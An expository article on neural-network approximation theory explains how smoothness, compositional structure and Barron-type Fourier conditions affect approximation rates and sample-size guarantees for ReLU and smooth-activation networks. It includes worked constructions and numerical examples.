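# How smoothness, compositional structure and symmetry improve approximation and sample-size guarantees for neural networks

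## What an approximation guarantee says

Approximation theory for neural networks studies how closely a network of a given size can match a given function, and how fast the error shrinks as the network grows. Statistical learning theory studies how many examples a network must be fitted to before it predicts well on new inputs. For a general function of many variables, both the necessary network size and the necessary number of examples grow exponentially with the number of variables. This is called the curse of dimensionality. All known ways to avoid it assume something more about the function, and judging how much each assumption helps requires knowing what the guarantees state and what they leave out.

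The function being approximated, called the target function f, takes D numbers as input (the pixel values of an image, say) and returns one number. D is the input dimension. Theorists usually rescale each of the D numbers to lie between 0 and 1, so that an input is a point in the D-dimensional unit cube.

### Networks and their size

Each unit in the first layer of a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of the D inputs, adds a constant and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, t). Each later layer does the same to the outputs of the layer before it. These are the hidden layers, and a weighted sum of the last one's outputs gives the network's output. The width N is the number of units in a hidden layer, the depth L is the number of hidden layers, and a shallow network has just one hidden layer. Since weighted sums and the ReLU are continuous and piecewise linear, the whole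 network is too, so its graph consists of flat facets that meet without gaps.

The weights and the added constants are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Neural Network Approximation*, a survey by DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), gives the exact count for a network with one output as (D+1)N + N(N+1)(L−1) + (N+1), which is 47,001 when D = 64, N = 100 and L = 5. The middle term accounts for most of the count once the network is a few layers deep and at least as wide as the input, so the total is roughly N²L, here 50,000.

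In 1989 George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and Kurt Hornik with two co-authors used different techniques to prove that shallow networks with S-shaped units can approximate any continuous function on the cube as closely as one likes. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues extended this universal approximation theorem to units that apply any continuous function that is not a polynomial, including the ReLU. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) review this history in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* and stress that the early theorems prove a suitable network exists but don't give the number of units it needs. DeVore and colleagues point out that polynomials and splines (polynomial pieces joined together) have the same universal approximation property.

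A crude way to approximate f is to divide the cube into cells of side δ and build a network that is nearly constant on each cell. Here δ is small enough that f hardly changes between two points whose coordinates all differ by less than δ. According to Mukherjee and Talukdar, a ReLU network with two hidden layers can do this with on the order of (1/δ)^D units. With δ = 1/10, that is about 100 units when D = 2 and about 10^64 when D = 64.

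### Worst-case error over a class of functions

To get from "some network exists" to a number, one has to say which functions are in play. The worst-case approximation error of networks of width N and depth L over a class of functions is

max over f in the class, of the min over networks φ, of the max over inputs x, of |f(x) − φ(x)|.

The approximation error is the largest gap anywhere in the cube between the hardest function f in the class and the network that best approximates it. The approximation rate is how fast this error falls as N and L grow. The network is chosen after f, so its parameters can be set using complete knowledge of f, which no learner has. But the bound also has to cover functions that would never come up in practice, so a particular target may be much easier to approximate than the rate suggests.

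The standard class is the Hölder class of smoothness s. For s = 1, it contains functions whose values at two points differ by no more than the distance between the points, measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. This property is called Lipschitz continuity. For s = 2, the first derivatives exist, are bounded and are themselves Lipschitz. In general, let m be the largest integer strictly below s. All derivatives up to order m exist and are at most 1 in size, and those of order m change by at most |x − y|^(s−m) between points x and y, so s can be fractional. Within distance h of any point, a Taylor polynomial of degree m then matches f up to an error of order h^s. With s = 2, halving h cuts this error bound to a quarter.

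Such a class contains infinitely many functions, but we can measure its size at a finite resolution ε. Its metric entropy is the logarithm of the number of functions in the smallest collection such that every member of the class lies within ε of some function in the collection. In base 2, this is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a member to accuracy ε. For the Hölder class, the entropy is of order ε^(−D/s). *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) builds a theory of the best possible network size on this classical estimate.

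Here is a sketch of where the exponent comes from. If we cut the cube into cells of side h = ε^(1/s), one Taylor polynomial per cell is accurate to about ε. There are (1/h)^D = ε^(−D/s) cells, a number exponential in D. A bounded number of bits per cell is enough, because the polynomial in one cell nearly determines the polynomial in the next. Much fewer bits would not be enough, because we can add a small bump of height about ε to f in each cell, choosing independently whether it points up or down, and stay in the class. This gives one free binary choice per cell.

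### Learning from noisy examples

In practice, f is unknown. In the usual model, nonparametric regression, the learner gets n examples, each consisting of an input X and a value Y = f(X) + noise. The inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and the noise is Gaussian. The learner fixes a class of networks and picks the one with the smallest average squared error on the examples, called the empirical risk minimizer. The expected error of this network is the expected squared difference between its output and f at a new input from the same distribution. The sample complexity is the number of examples needed to bring the expected error below a given target.

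The link between this problem and approximation is an inequality. Suppose that some network in the class matches f to within ε. Then the expected squared error of the empirical risk minimizer is at most a constant times

ε² + (metric entropy of the network class + 1)/n.

Ou and Bölcskei (2024) state it in this form in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, with the entropy measured at resolution ε² and a constant that depends on the noise level and the size of the functions. Most of the proof technique comes from Schmidt-Hieber (2017), *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*.

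The ε² term is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the learner to networks. The other term is the estimation error, and a finite class shows where it comes from. Suppose the class has M candidate functions, one of them equal to f, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Take a wrong candidate whose mean squared difference from f, over the n inputs, is δ². It fits the examples better than f only if the noise correlates strongly enough with the difference between the two functions, which has probability at most exp(−nδ²/8). The probability that any of the candidates at least that far from f fits better than f is therefore at most M·exp(−nδ²/8), which becomes small as δ² rises above 8·log(M)/n. So a learner that chooses among M functions should expect a squared error of order log(M)/n. For an infinite class, the metric entropy takes the place of log M.

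This inequality does not show a third source of error, which arises when training stops at a network that fits the examples worse than the best one in the class. Li and Kutyniok, in *Expressivity of deep neural networks*, include this optimization error as a separate term alongside the other two. Schmidt-Hieber showed that when this error is large, it appears in the lower bound on the prediction error as well as the upper bound, so it is not an artefact of the proofs. Theorems about the empirical risk minimizer set it to zero.

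The two remaining terms pull against each other, and the sample-complexity bound comes out of balancing them. Let H be the entropy of the network class. By the count of the previous section, a class with entropy H can at best approximate the whole Hölder class to about ε = H^(−s/D), and ReLU networks do reach this, as Nagler proved. The total error is then of order

H^(−2s/D) + H/n.

With D = 2, s = 2, n = 1,000 and all constants set to 1, a small class with H = 3 has an approximation error of 0.111 and an estimation error of 0.003. For a large class with H = 100, the approximation error falls to 0.0001 and the estimation error rises to 0.1. At H = 10 both errors are 0.01, and their sum is close to its minimum. For general D, s and n, the two errors are equal at H = n^(D/(2s+D)), where their sum is of order n^(−2s/(2s+D)).

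### Stone's rate and the distance to the nearest example

No method does better. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, had settled the matter before any of the network theorems existed: for a target with s derivatives, the best achievable error shrinks like n^(−s/(2s+D)), and squaring gives

n^(−2s/(2s+D)).

This is the minimax rate, the best error that any method, neural network or not, can guarantee over the entire class. Ou and Bölcskei describe a general theorem for deriving such a rate from the class alone, by solving κ² = (entropy at accuracy κ)/n for κ². Substituting κ^(−D/s) for the entropy gives Stone's exponent. The curse of dimensionality therefore comes from the class of functions, and no architecture or training method can remove it while the class stays the same.

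As a running example, let s = 2, let the target squared error be 0.01, and set every constant to 1. A squared error of 0.01 is a typical error of 0.1, so a Taylor polynomial is accurate enough on cells of side h, where h² = 0.1 and h is about 0.32. Each cell also needs 100 examples to average noise of variance 1 down to 0.01. For D = 2 there are 10 cells, hence about 10^3 examples. For D = 64, the number of pixels in an 8-by-8 greyscale image, there are 10^32 cells, hence about 10^34 examples, which would take some 300 million years to collect at a billion billion per second.

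Smoothness limits how much f can change over short distances, but in high dimension even the nearest example is usually far from the point where one wants a prediction. If n examples are spread evenly over the D-dimensional unit cube, a smaller cube needs side n^(−1/D) to contain one example on average. With a million examples, that side is 0.001 for D = 2 and 0.81 for D = 64. For D = 64, the nearest example to a new input typically differs from it by 0.4 or more, out of a possible 1, in at least one coordinate, and a Lipschitz condition allows f to change by that much between them.

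These figures ignore constants, which can be enormous. In Schmidt-Hieber's construction, the bound on the number of nonzero parameters contains the factor (D+s+1)^(D+3), which is more than 10^122 for D = 64 and s = 2. For approximation, Nagler's newer construction replaces such factors with constants that grow only polynomially in D. The lower bounds also have constants, which may shrink as D grows, so 10^34 is not a forecast for any actual problem and could be too high or too low. The exponent is more reliable. With s = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as many examples for D = 2 and 2^17, or 131,072, times as many for D = 64. Schmidt-Hieber calls rates of this kind "extremely slow" for the input dimensions that are common in applications, and says the huge samples available there are far from enough to compensate.

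### Three kinds of structure

Faster rates require a smaller class of functions, which means assuming more about f. The rate does not establish whether anyone can check these assumptions from data, or whether training finds the network that the theorem shows to exist.

Stone's formula already includes smoothness, and raising s towards D offsets much of the effect of a large D. With constants still at 1, D = 64 and s = 64 need the same 10^3 examples as D = 2 and s = 2. Compositional structure means that f is a chain of component functions that each depend on only a few variables. For example, a function of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ might first combine x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, then combine the two results. The rate can then depend on the number of variables in a component instead of on D. Symmetry means that a group of transformations, such as reorderings or rotations of the inputs, leaves f unchanged,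 so one example also gives the value of f at every transformed copy of its input.

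## How a ReLU network approximates a smooth function

Nearly every proof that ReLU networks approximate smooth functions at a good rate follows the same plan, which *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (Nagler and Langer, 2026) describes as the standard strategy. The network finds which small cell of the input cube contains the input, looks up the Taylor coefficients of f for that cell, and evaluates the Taylor polynomial. The proofs differ mainly in how the network stores the coefficients, and most of the improvement since 2016 has come from storing them more compactly.

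### The Taylor network

Divide each axis into K equal parts, which gives K^D cells of side 1/K. On each cell, the Taylor polynomial around the cell's lower corner matches f to within order K^(−s). For an input x, the network then has to do the following:

1. Round each coordinate down to a multiple of 1/K, which gives the corner of the cell, and subtract the corner from x to get the offset.
2. Retrieve the Taylor coefficients that belong to this corner.
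3. Compute the monomials, which are the products of powers of the offsets.
4. Multiply each coefficient by its monomial and add up the results.
5. Repair the output near cell borders, where the rounding fails.

For example, with D = 2, s = 2 and K = 10, there are 100 cells and the Taylor error is about 0.01. For x = (0.37, 0.82), the corner is (0.3, 0.8) and the offset is (0.07, 0.02). The network retrieves the value a of f at the corner and the slopes b₁ and b₂ in the two directions, and returns a + 0.07·b₁ + 0.02·b₂. It has to multiply even though the polynomial has degree one, because both the slopes and the offset depend on x.

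The slopes can be less accurate than the value. An offset is at most 0.1, so an error of 0.1 in a slope shifts the output by at most 0.01. In general, a derivative of order j only needs accuracy K^(−(s−j)). The example stores 300 numbers in total. With D = 64 and s = 2, each cell needs only 65 numbers, but there are 10^64 cells.

### Finding the cell

Rounding down is a staircase function, and a ReLU network can't reproduce its jumps because the network's output is continuous. The network can reproduce the flat steps exactly except in a thin strip just before each jump, where its output rises steeply to the next step.

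With one hidden layer, a ReLU network needs one unit per breakpoint to represent a piecewise linear function. Two hidden layers need far fewer units, because a unit in the second layer creates a new breakpoint wherever its input crosses zero. Nagler arranges the breakpoints in N groups of N. About 3N first-layer units are enough to make the input of each second-layer unit cross zero once in every group, so about 2N second-layer units produce N² breakpoints. Chaining L such blocks, each adding its own stretch of the function to a running total, gives N²L breakpoints with width of order N and depth of order L.

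For an input inside one of the strips, the rounding is wrong and the retrieved numbers may be meaningless. The fix is to evaluate the network at 2D + 1 points, spaced one strip width apart along a diagonal through x, and output the median of the results. In each coordinate, at most one of these points falls in a strip, so at most D results are bad and the median lies between two good ones. Jianfeng Lu and colleagues, who introduced median smoothing in 2021, treated one coordinate at a time and needed 3^D copies of the network. For D = 64, that is about 3 × 10^30 copies, compared with 129 for the diagonal method.

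### Squares and products

Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed how to multiply cheaply with ReLUs, starting from the function x². The building block is a tent, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) + 2·ReLU(x − 1).

Let T_j be T applied j times. T maps each half of the interval onto the whole interval, so each further application doubles the number of teeth, and T_j is a sawtooth with 2^(j−1) teeth. Matus Telgarsky used this sawtooth in his 2015 work on what deep networks can do that shallow ones can't.

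Now replace x² by straight chords between grid points of spacing h. On the interval from a to a + h, the chord lies above the parabola, and the gap is largest at the midpoint, where it equals

(a² + (a+h)²)/2 − (a + h/2)² = h²/4.

The gap does not depend on a. Halving the grid spacing therefore lowers the chords by h²/4 at every midpoint, by nothing at the old grid points, and linearly in between. This correction is a sawtooth of height h²/4. At the j-th halving h is 2^(−(j−1)), so the correction is 4^(−j)·T_j(x). The chord across the whole interval from 0 to 1 is x itself, so after r halvings we have

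S_r(x) = x − T_1(x)/4 − T_2(x)/16 − … − T_r(x)/4^r,

and the largest remaining error is 4^(−(r+1)). For x = 0.3, the tent values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so S_1, S_2 and S_3 are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.09375. The true value is 0.09.

Each extra layer divides the largest error by four. According to *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), width 5 and about ½·log₂(1/ε) layers are enough for error ε, so about ten layers are enough for an error of one millionth. A shallow network with N units has at most N + 1 linear pieces, so its error on x² falls only in proportion to 1/N², and an error of one millionth takes several hundred units.

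Products follow from squares through the polarization identity

uv = 2·((u+v)/2)² − u²/2 − v²/2.

Three copies of the squaring network therefore approximate a product with at most 2 + ½ + ½ = 3 times the error of one copy. Chains of products then give the monomials. Nagler fits about log₂ N halvings into each block of layers, so a network with width of order N and depth of order L approximates a square with error N^(−L). With N = 100 and L = 5 this is 10^(−10), far below any realistic Taylor error. The arithmetic adds little to the size of the network, most of which goes to storing the coefficients.

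### Packing many coefficients into one weight

The obvious way to store the coefficients is to give each its own weight. Yarotsky (2016) used this approach to prove that one architecture, with depth of order log(1/ε) and order ε^(−D/s)·log(1/ε) weights, can approximate every function in the class to within ε.

With this kind of storage there can't be more cells than weights, and a network has about N²L weights. But a weight is a real number, so it can hold a long string of digits. In 1998 Peter Bartlett, Vitaly Maiorov and Ron Meir found a method, now called bit extraction, for a network to read such a string. Suppose a number θ between 0 and 1 has binary digits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. The first digit b₁ is 1 if θ is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The number 2θ − b₁ then has the digits b₂, b₃ and so on, so repeating the step reads the digits one by one.

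A ReLU network is continuous, so it needs a steep ramp to extract the first binary digit of θ. If θ has 50 binary digits, then 1/2 and the largest admissible number below it have different first digits but are only 2^(−50) apart. A ramp that gets both digits right must have a slope of at least 2^50, or about 10^15. In general, the weights grow exponentially with the number of digits.

Nagler credits Ou and co-authors with the remedy, which is to write the same zeros and ones in base 3. The digit 2 never occurs. If the first digit is 0, then θ is at most 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/6, and if it is 1, then θ is at least 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 1/3 stays the same however long the string is, and

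b₁ = ReLU(6θ − 1) − ReLU(6θ − 2)

gives the first digit exactly, with a slope of 6. For the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, the stored number is 1/3 + 1/27 + 1/81 = 31/81, or about 0.383. The formula gives 1.296 − 0.296 = 1. The remainder 3θ − 1 is 4/27, which gives 0, and the next two remainders, 4/9 and 1/3, both give 1.

A layer of width N can read about log N digits at once, since it has enough units to distinguish all strings of that length, so order L layers read L·log N digits. The breakpoint construction lets the network hold N²L different strings. The total is of order

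N²L² log N digits,

although the network has only about N²L weights.

### Storing differences instead of values

Storing each coefficient separately to accuracy K^(−s) takes on the order of log K digits. If the depth is at most some power of the width, the network then has capacity for about N²L² cells, and the error is (N²L²)^(−s/D). Yang (2024), in *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions*, proved this rate for every s, with weights that grow at least exponentially with the depth. Nagler and Langer reduced the weights to order N, but their construction needs a depth of L + L·√(log L/log N). Both results fall short of the network's capacity by a logarithmic factor.

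The waste is avoidable because neighbouring coefficients of a smooth function are related. For s ≤ 1, the values of f in neighbouring cells differ by at most K^(−s), which is one step of the required accuracy. After rounding, each value is therefore −1, 0 or 1 steps from the previous one, so one digit per cell is enough. Zuowei Shen and colleagues used this in 2022.

For s = 2 the trick fails, because neighbouring values can differ by 1/K, which is K steps of size K^(−2). But the second differences, meaning the differences between consecutive differences, are again of order K^(−2). For example, suppose f(x) = x² on a single axis, with K = 1,000 and an accuracy of one millionth. In units of a millionth, the values at the grid points are 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on up to nearly a million, and the larger ones take 20 binary digits each. The first differences are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the second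 differences are all 2. A network that stores the starting value 0, the starting difference 1 and a string of 2s can rebuild the whole row by taking running sums twice.

Nagler's paper of October 2026 extends this to every s. The network stores differences of order ⌈s⌉, with one digit per cell. These digits take more values than just 0 and 1, so the base must also be larger. For s = 2, the digits run from 0 to 32 and the base is 34. The one unused digit preserves the gap that keeps the weights small.

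The network processes about log N cells at a time and passes the current value and its lower differences on to the next batch. This keeps all the weights at order N or below. Rebuilding a value from a long string in a single formula would require large weights, because the binomial coefficients in the formula grow with the length of the string. Rearranging the network then reduces the weights to at most 1, but widens the network by a constant factor and roughly doubles its depth.

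With several variables, the grid has to become a single sequence, and the differences are no longer small at the jump from the end of one row to the start of the next. Reordering the grid points doesn't help. The function f(x) = x₁ takes each of its K values at K^(D−1) grid points, but a sequence of such values whose second differences are much smaller than 1/K must either be constant or take each value at most once. Nagler leaves a gap between consecutive rows and fills it with a Hermite bridge, a polynomial that matches the derivatives at both ends. The bridges lengthen the sequence only from K^D to about 2K^D. The slopes and higher coefficients have fewer derivatives than f, but they also need less accuracy, and they too take one digit each.

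### The exact rate

With a bounded number of digits per cell, K^D can be of order N²L² log N. The Taylor error K^(−s) then becomes

(N²L² log N)^(−s/D).

Nagler proved that ReLU networks with width of order N, depth of order L and weights of size at most 1 reach this error for the whole Hölder class, for every s > 0 and every D. N and L can be chosen independently.

Networks of this size can't do better, and the proof compares two entropies. Ou and Bölcskei determined the metric entropy of ReLU networks with weights of size at most B, up to constant factors. At accuracy ε it is of order

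N²L · log((N+1)^L · B^L / ε).

The factor N²L is the number of weights. The logarithm is the number of binary digits that matter in each weight, because a small change in one weight can grow by a factor of about N·B in every layer before the output. For N = 100, L = 5, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 40 binary digits per weight, or 2 million in total. The upper bound was already known, but Ou and Bölcskei were the first to prove a matching lower bound.

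If B is at most a power of N, the entropy at the relevant accuracy is of order N²L² log N. A class with entropy H can approximate the whole Hölder class to about H^(−s/D) at best, so the rate above cannot be improved. In 2020 DeVore and colleagues listed matching upper and lower bounds for ReLU networks among the field's fundamental open questions. Nagler's result settles this question for Hölder classes, except for networks that have arbitrarily large weights and are extremely deep compared with their width.

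### What a wider or deeper network buys

The table below sets all constants to 1 and s to 2, and starts from a network of width 100 and depth 5. The theorem's constants are larger, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

| Width and depth | Parameters, D = 2 | Error, D = 2 | Parameters, D = 64 | Error, D = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 5 | 40,801 | 8.7 × 10^(−7) | 47,001 | 0.647 |
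| 200 and 5 | 161,601 | 1.9 × 10^(−7) | 174,001 | 0.616 |
| 100 and 10 | 91,301 | 2.2 × 10^(−7) | 97,501 | 0.619 |

For D = 2, doubling the depth divides the error by 4 and roughly doubles the number of parameters. Doubling the width divides the error by 4.6 but quadruples the number of parameters. For D = 64, either change lowers the error by less than 5%, and halving the error would require making N·L about 65,000 times larger.

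Adding depth therefore reduces the error faster per parameter than adding width. If the width stays fixed and the depth grows, the error falls like P^(−2s/D) in the number of parameters P, while at fixed depth it falls only like P^(−s/D), up to a logarithm. The doubled exponent relies on bit extraction, which requires weights that can jump when f changes slightly. *Riemannian Neural Optimal Transport* (2026) summarises a result by Yarotsky and Anton Zhevnerchuk that s/D is the best possible exponent if the weights must depend continuously on f.

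Width and depth are no longer interchangeable when the target function is analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. In *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, Lai, Sun and Wang (2026) obtained errors of N^(−C·L^τ) for such functions, where C is a constant and τ depends on how the width N compares with the depth L. When N is roughly L^D, τ equals 1. Doubling the depth then squares the error bound, and no ReLU network can achieve an error of smaller order than N^(−2L) for the whole class.

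### How the rate improved

Hrushikesh Mhaskar showed in 1996 that shallow networks with a smooth activation function need about ε^(−D/s) units. Yarotsky's 2016 construction gave deep ReLU networks the same exponent, so their error falls roughly as P^(−s/D), where P, here and in the table, is the number of parameters. His 2018 theorem, which *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) restates, used very deep networks to double the error exponent to 2s/D for functions with s ≤ 1. Jonathan Siegel extended the doubled exponent in 2023 to Sobolev and Besov classes, which bound the size of derivatives only in an average sense. Yang then let both width and depth vary for these classes. Widths and depths in the table leave out constant factors.

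| Year | Work | Width and depth | Worst-case error | Remaining limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Mhaskar | N and one layer, smooth activation | N^(−s/D) | No control over the size of the weights |
| 2016 | Yarotsky | Depth log(1/ε) | (P/log P)^(−s/D) | Extra logarithm, one coefficient per weight |
| 2018 | Yarotsky, second paper | Fixed width, depth L | L^(−2s/D) | Only s ≤ 1 |
| 2020 | Schmidt-Hieber (preprint 2017) | N² and log N | N^(−2s/D) | Most weights must be zero |
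| 2021 | Lu and colleagues | N log N and L log L | (N²L²)^(−s/D) | Only whole-number s, extra logarithms |
| 2023 | Siegel | Fixed width, depth L | L^(−2s/D) | Only fixed width |
| 2024 | Yang | N and L | (N²L²)^(−s/D) | Weights exponential in the depth |
| 2026 | Nagler | N and L | (N²L² log N)^(−s/D) | None in the rate, for weights up to a power of N |

The last improvement in the error is a factor of (log N)^(s/D). With N = 100, this factor is 4.6 for s = D = 2 but only 1.05 for s = 2 and D = 64, so it hardly matters for approximation alone in high dimension. It matters more for learning, because oversized weights increase the entropy and the estimation error grows with the entropy. Nagler calculates that the weights in Yang's networks raise the entropy from N²L² log N to N²L³ log N.

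### Why the logarithms mattered for learning

The expected squared error of the empirical risk minimizer is at most of order ε² plus entropy divided by n. If N²L² log N is of order n^(D/(2s+D)), both terms are of order

n^(−2s/(2s+D)),

which is Stone's minimax rate with no logarithmic factor. Nagler's theorem allows any distribution of the inputs on the cube. It also tolerates imperfect training, as long as the average squared error on the examples is within n^(−2s/(2s+D)) of the best in the class. For ReLU networks, a rate without logarithms was previously available only for Lipschitz functions, for which Ou and Bölcskei removed a factor of (log n)^6.

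Yang's bound has the same power of n, multiplied by (log n)^4. Theorists often ignore such factors, but for s = 1 and D = 10 the bound is

n^(−1/6) · (log n)^4.

The bound is proportional to n^(−1/6)(log n)⁴, which increases until log n = 24, where n is about 2.6 × 10^10, so more data makes the bound worse up to that point. With the constant set to 1, the bound is about 720 for a thousand examples, 3,600 for a million and 6,100 at its peak. For a target with values between −1 and 1, always predicting 0 has a squared error of at most 1, and the bound doesn't get below 1 until n is about 10^49. Without the logarithms, the bound would be 0.32 for a thousand examples and 0.1 for a million.

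All of these are upper bounds, and the true error can be far smaller, so a rising bound doesn't show that networks predict worse with ten billion examples than with a thousand. Without the logarithms, the bound falls with every additional example, as one would expect of the error itself. The new bound still contains a constant that depends on s, D and the noise. Nagler does not compute this constant, so the new bound doesn't guarantee an error of 0.1 from a million examples either.

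### Activations other than ReLU

Replacing the ReLU with another continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many breakpoints changes the necessary network size by at most a constant factor. Yarotsky showed that a network using such a function can match a ReLU network exactly on any bounded set of inputs, with at most twice as many units and four times as many weights.

Smooth activations make a larger difference, because they can multiply without depth. Let φ be a smooth activation whose second derivative at 0 is not zero, such as GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. Then

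(φ(hx) − 2φ(0) + φ(−hx)) / (h²·φ''(0))

approaches x² as h shrinks. Two units in one layer therefore square a number as accurately as one likes, but the output weights grow like 1/h². This is how Mhaskar's shallow networks could reach the optimal rate, and it also explains why the size of their weights was a problem. Without a limit on the weights there is no bound on the entropy of this kind, and so no guarantee for learning.

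*Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) constructs networks whose error falls like P^(−s/D) in the number of parameters P, while the weights grow only as a power of 1/ε. For every s, the depth is 6 if the error is averaged over the cube and 7 if it is the largest error anywhere on the cube. To limit the width, the network finds which cell of a coarse grid of K^D cells contains the input, then the input's position inside that cell, so a width of order K^D handles K^(2D) fine cells. The empirical risk minimizer in this class achieves Stone's rate up to a single factor of log n. The theorem covers GELU, SiLU, tanh and the sigmoid, but not SwiGLU, a gated unit common in language models, which grows too fast for the current proof.

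ReLU networks of fixed depth can't match this. Liu and colleagues proved that in one variable, the worst-case error of a ReLU network with L hidden layers and width N is at least of order N^(−2·min(L, s)), up to logarithms. With one hidden layer, the worst-case error can't fall faster than about 1/N², however smooth the target is. This is consistent with Nagler's theorem, where the depth is L times a constant that depends on s. Such constants can be large. For whole-number s, Yang cites a fixed-depth construction by Lu and colleagues with 108s² + 2D layers, which is 436 layers for s = D = 2.

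Liu and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on a smooth random target, tuning the learning rate and regularization separately for each activation. As the number of examples grew, the error fell faster for tanh and GELU than for ReLU. This agrees with the theory, though they acknowledge that differences in how well the networks trained may have contributed.

Smooth activations don't improve on the best exponents, however. Deep ReLU networks of fixed width reach P^(−2s/D), and Lai and colleagues cite a result that sigmoid, tanh and softplus networks can imitate any ReLU network at twice the depth and three times the width. This result covers the function's values but not its derivatives. The choice of activation matters more for derivatives, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and can approximate a target and its first derivatives but not its higher ones. This limits the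 use of ReLU networks in methods for solving differential equations, where the higher derivatives appear in the equation.

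## Function classes with rates that barely depend on dimension

No network avoids the curse of dimensionality on a Hölder class with fixed s, so a rate that barely depends on D requires a different class of functions. Barron's class, from 1993, limits how strongly a function oscillates. Mixed and anisotropic smoothness, two older ideas from approximation theory, require more derivatives in some combinations of variables than in others.

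### Barron's class

Any reasonably well-behaved function is a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector ω, which points in the direction in which the wave oscillates and whose length |ω| says how fast it does so. The Fourier transform f̂(ω) gives the strength of each wave. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered the functions for which

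C = ∫ |ω| · |f̂(ω)| dω

is finite. This is the first moment of the Fourier transform, the total strength of the waves weighted by their frequency. For every such f, every N and every distribution of inputs on the ball of radius 1, there is a shallow network with N sigmoid units whose mean squared error is at most

(2C)²/N.

The dimension does not appear in the rate. The error here is an average over inputs, a weaker measure than the worst-case error of the previous section.

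The proof relies on a sampling argument that Barron credits to Maurey. Suppose f(x) is the mean of g(x) when g is drawn at random from a collection of functions bounded by b in absolute value. Draw N of them independently and let f_N be their average. At each x, f_N(x) has mean f(x) and variance at most b²/N, so the expected mean squared error is at most b²/N. Some choice of N functions must do at least as well as the expectation. The bound doesn't depend on the number of variables, because the variance of an average depends only on the number of draws and the variance of each draw.

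It remains to write f as an average of units:

1. f(x) − f(0) is the integral over ω of |f̂(ω)| · (cos(ω·x + θ) − cos θ), where θ is the phase of the wave.
2. Multiply and divide by |ω|/C. The factor |ω|·|f̂(ω)|/C integrates to 1, so it is a probability density. The other factor is (C/|ω|)·(cos(ω·x + θ) − cos θ), which is at most C in size on the unit ball because the slope of the cosine is at most 1.
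3. Each of these waves varies along a single direction, with slope at most C. A fine staircase approximates it, and the heights of the steps add up to at most C on either side of zero, or 2C in all.
4. Hence f − f(0) is an average of step functions of height at most 2C, and a steep sigmoid is as close to a step as one likes. So b = 2C.

ReLU units need a stronger condition. A finite second Fourier moment, with |ω|² in place of |ω|, is enough to write f as an average of ReLU ramps.

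### The Gaussian and other examples

The Fourier transform of f(x) = exp(−|x|²/2) is a Gaussian density. C is therefore the average length of a standard normal vector in D dimensions, which is at most √D. For D = 64, C is at most 8 and the bound is 256/N, so a squared error of 0.01 takes at most 25,600 units, or about 1.7 million parameters. The Taylor construction with s = 2 needed 10^32 cells for the same accuracy.

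The bound also depends on the region. On the unit cube, Barron's bound replaces the length of ω with the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, which gives 2D²/(πN) for the Gaussian. The same accuracy then takes about 261,000 units.

Even the smaller figure is probably far too high. On the unit ball this Gaussian takes values between 0.61 and 1, so approximating it by the constant 0.8 gives a squared error of at most 0.04. Barron's bound falls below 0.04 only when N exceeds 6,400.

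The Gaussian is also an unusually favourable case. Barron notes that for functions that depend only on |x|, C is typically exponentially large in D. Products show how such growth can happen. Suppose a function of one variable has values between −1 and 1, and the total strength of its waves, ∫|ĝ|, is 1.2. If 64 copies are multiplied together, one per coordinate, their strengths multiply too, so C is at least 1.2^63, or about 97,000, times as large as for one factor. The number of units in the bound is proportional to C², so it grows by a factor of at least 9 × 10^9. The rate is still 1/N, because only the constant grows.

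C stays moderate for other functions. If f depends on x only through one weighted sum of its coordinates, and the weight vector has length 1, C doesn't depend on D. For a sum of such functions, C is at most the sum of their individual values of C.

### Fixed features do much worse

In the sampling argument, the units depend on f. A method that fixes N functions in advance and only adjusts their weights can't match its rate. Barron proved that for any choice of the N functions, some function with a given C has a mean squared error of at least order N^(−2/D).

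If we project 2N orthogonal functions of length 1 onto an N-dimensional space, the squared lengths of the projections add up to at most N, so at least one function loses half or more of its squared length. Barron's class contains exponentially many orthogonal waves of the same frequency, so linear combinations of a fixed set of N functions must approximate some of them poorly.

### The sharp rate for shallow networks

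A more natural class for a given activation consists of the functions that are averages of its units. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, studied these variation spaces for ReLU^k units, which compute max(0, t)^k. Here k = 1 is the ReLU and k = 0 is a step. The inner weights of each unit have length 1 and its bias lies in a bounded range. The variation norm of f is the smallest total size of output weights with which a network, possibly infinitely wide, can represent f. If the norm is at most 1, the best error of a network with N units, again averaged over inputs, is of order

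N^(−1/2 − (2k+1)/(2D)),

and the exponent can't be improved as long as the output weights stay bounded.

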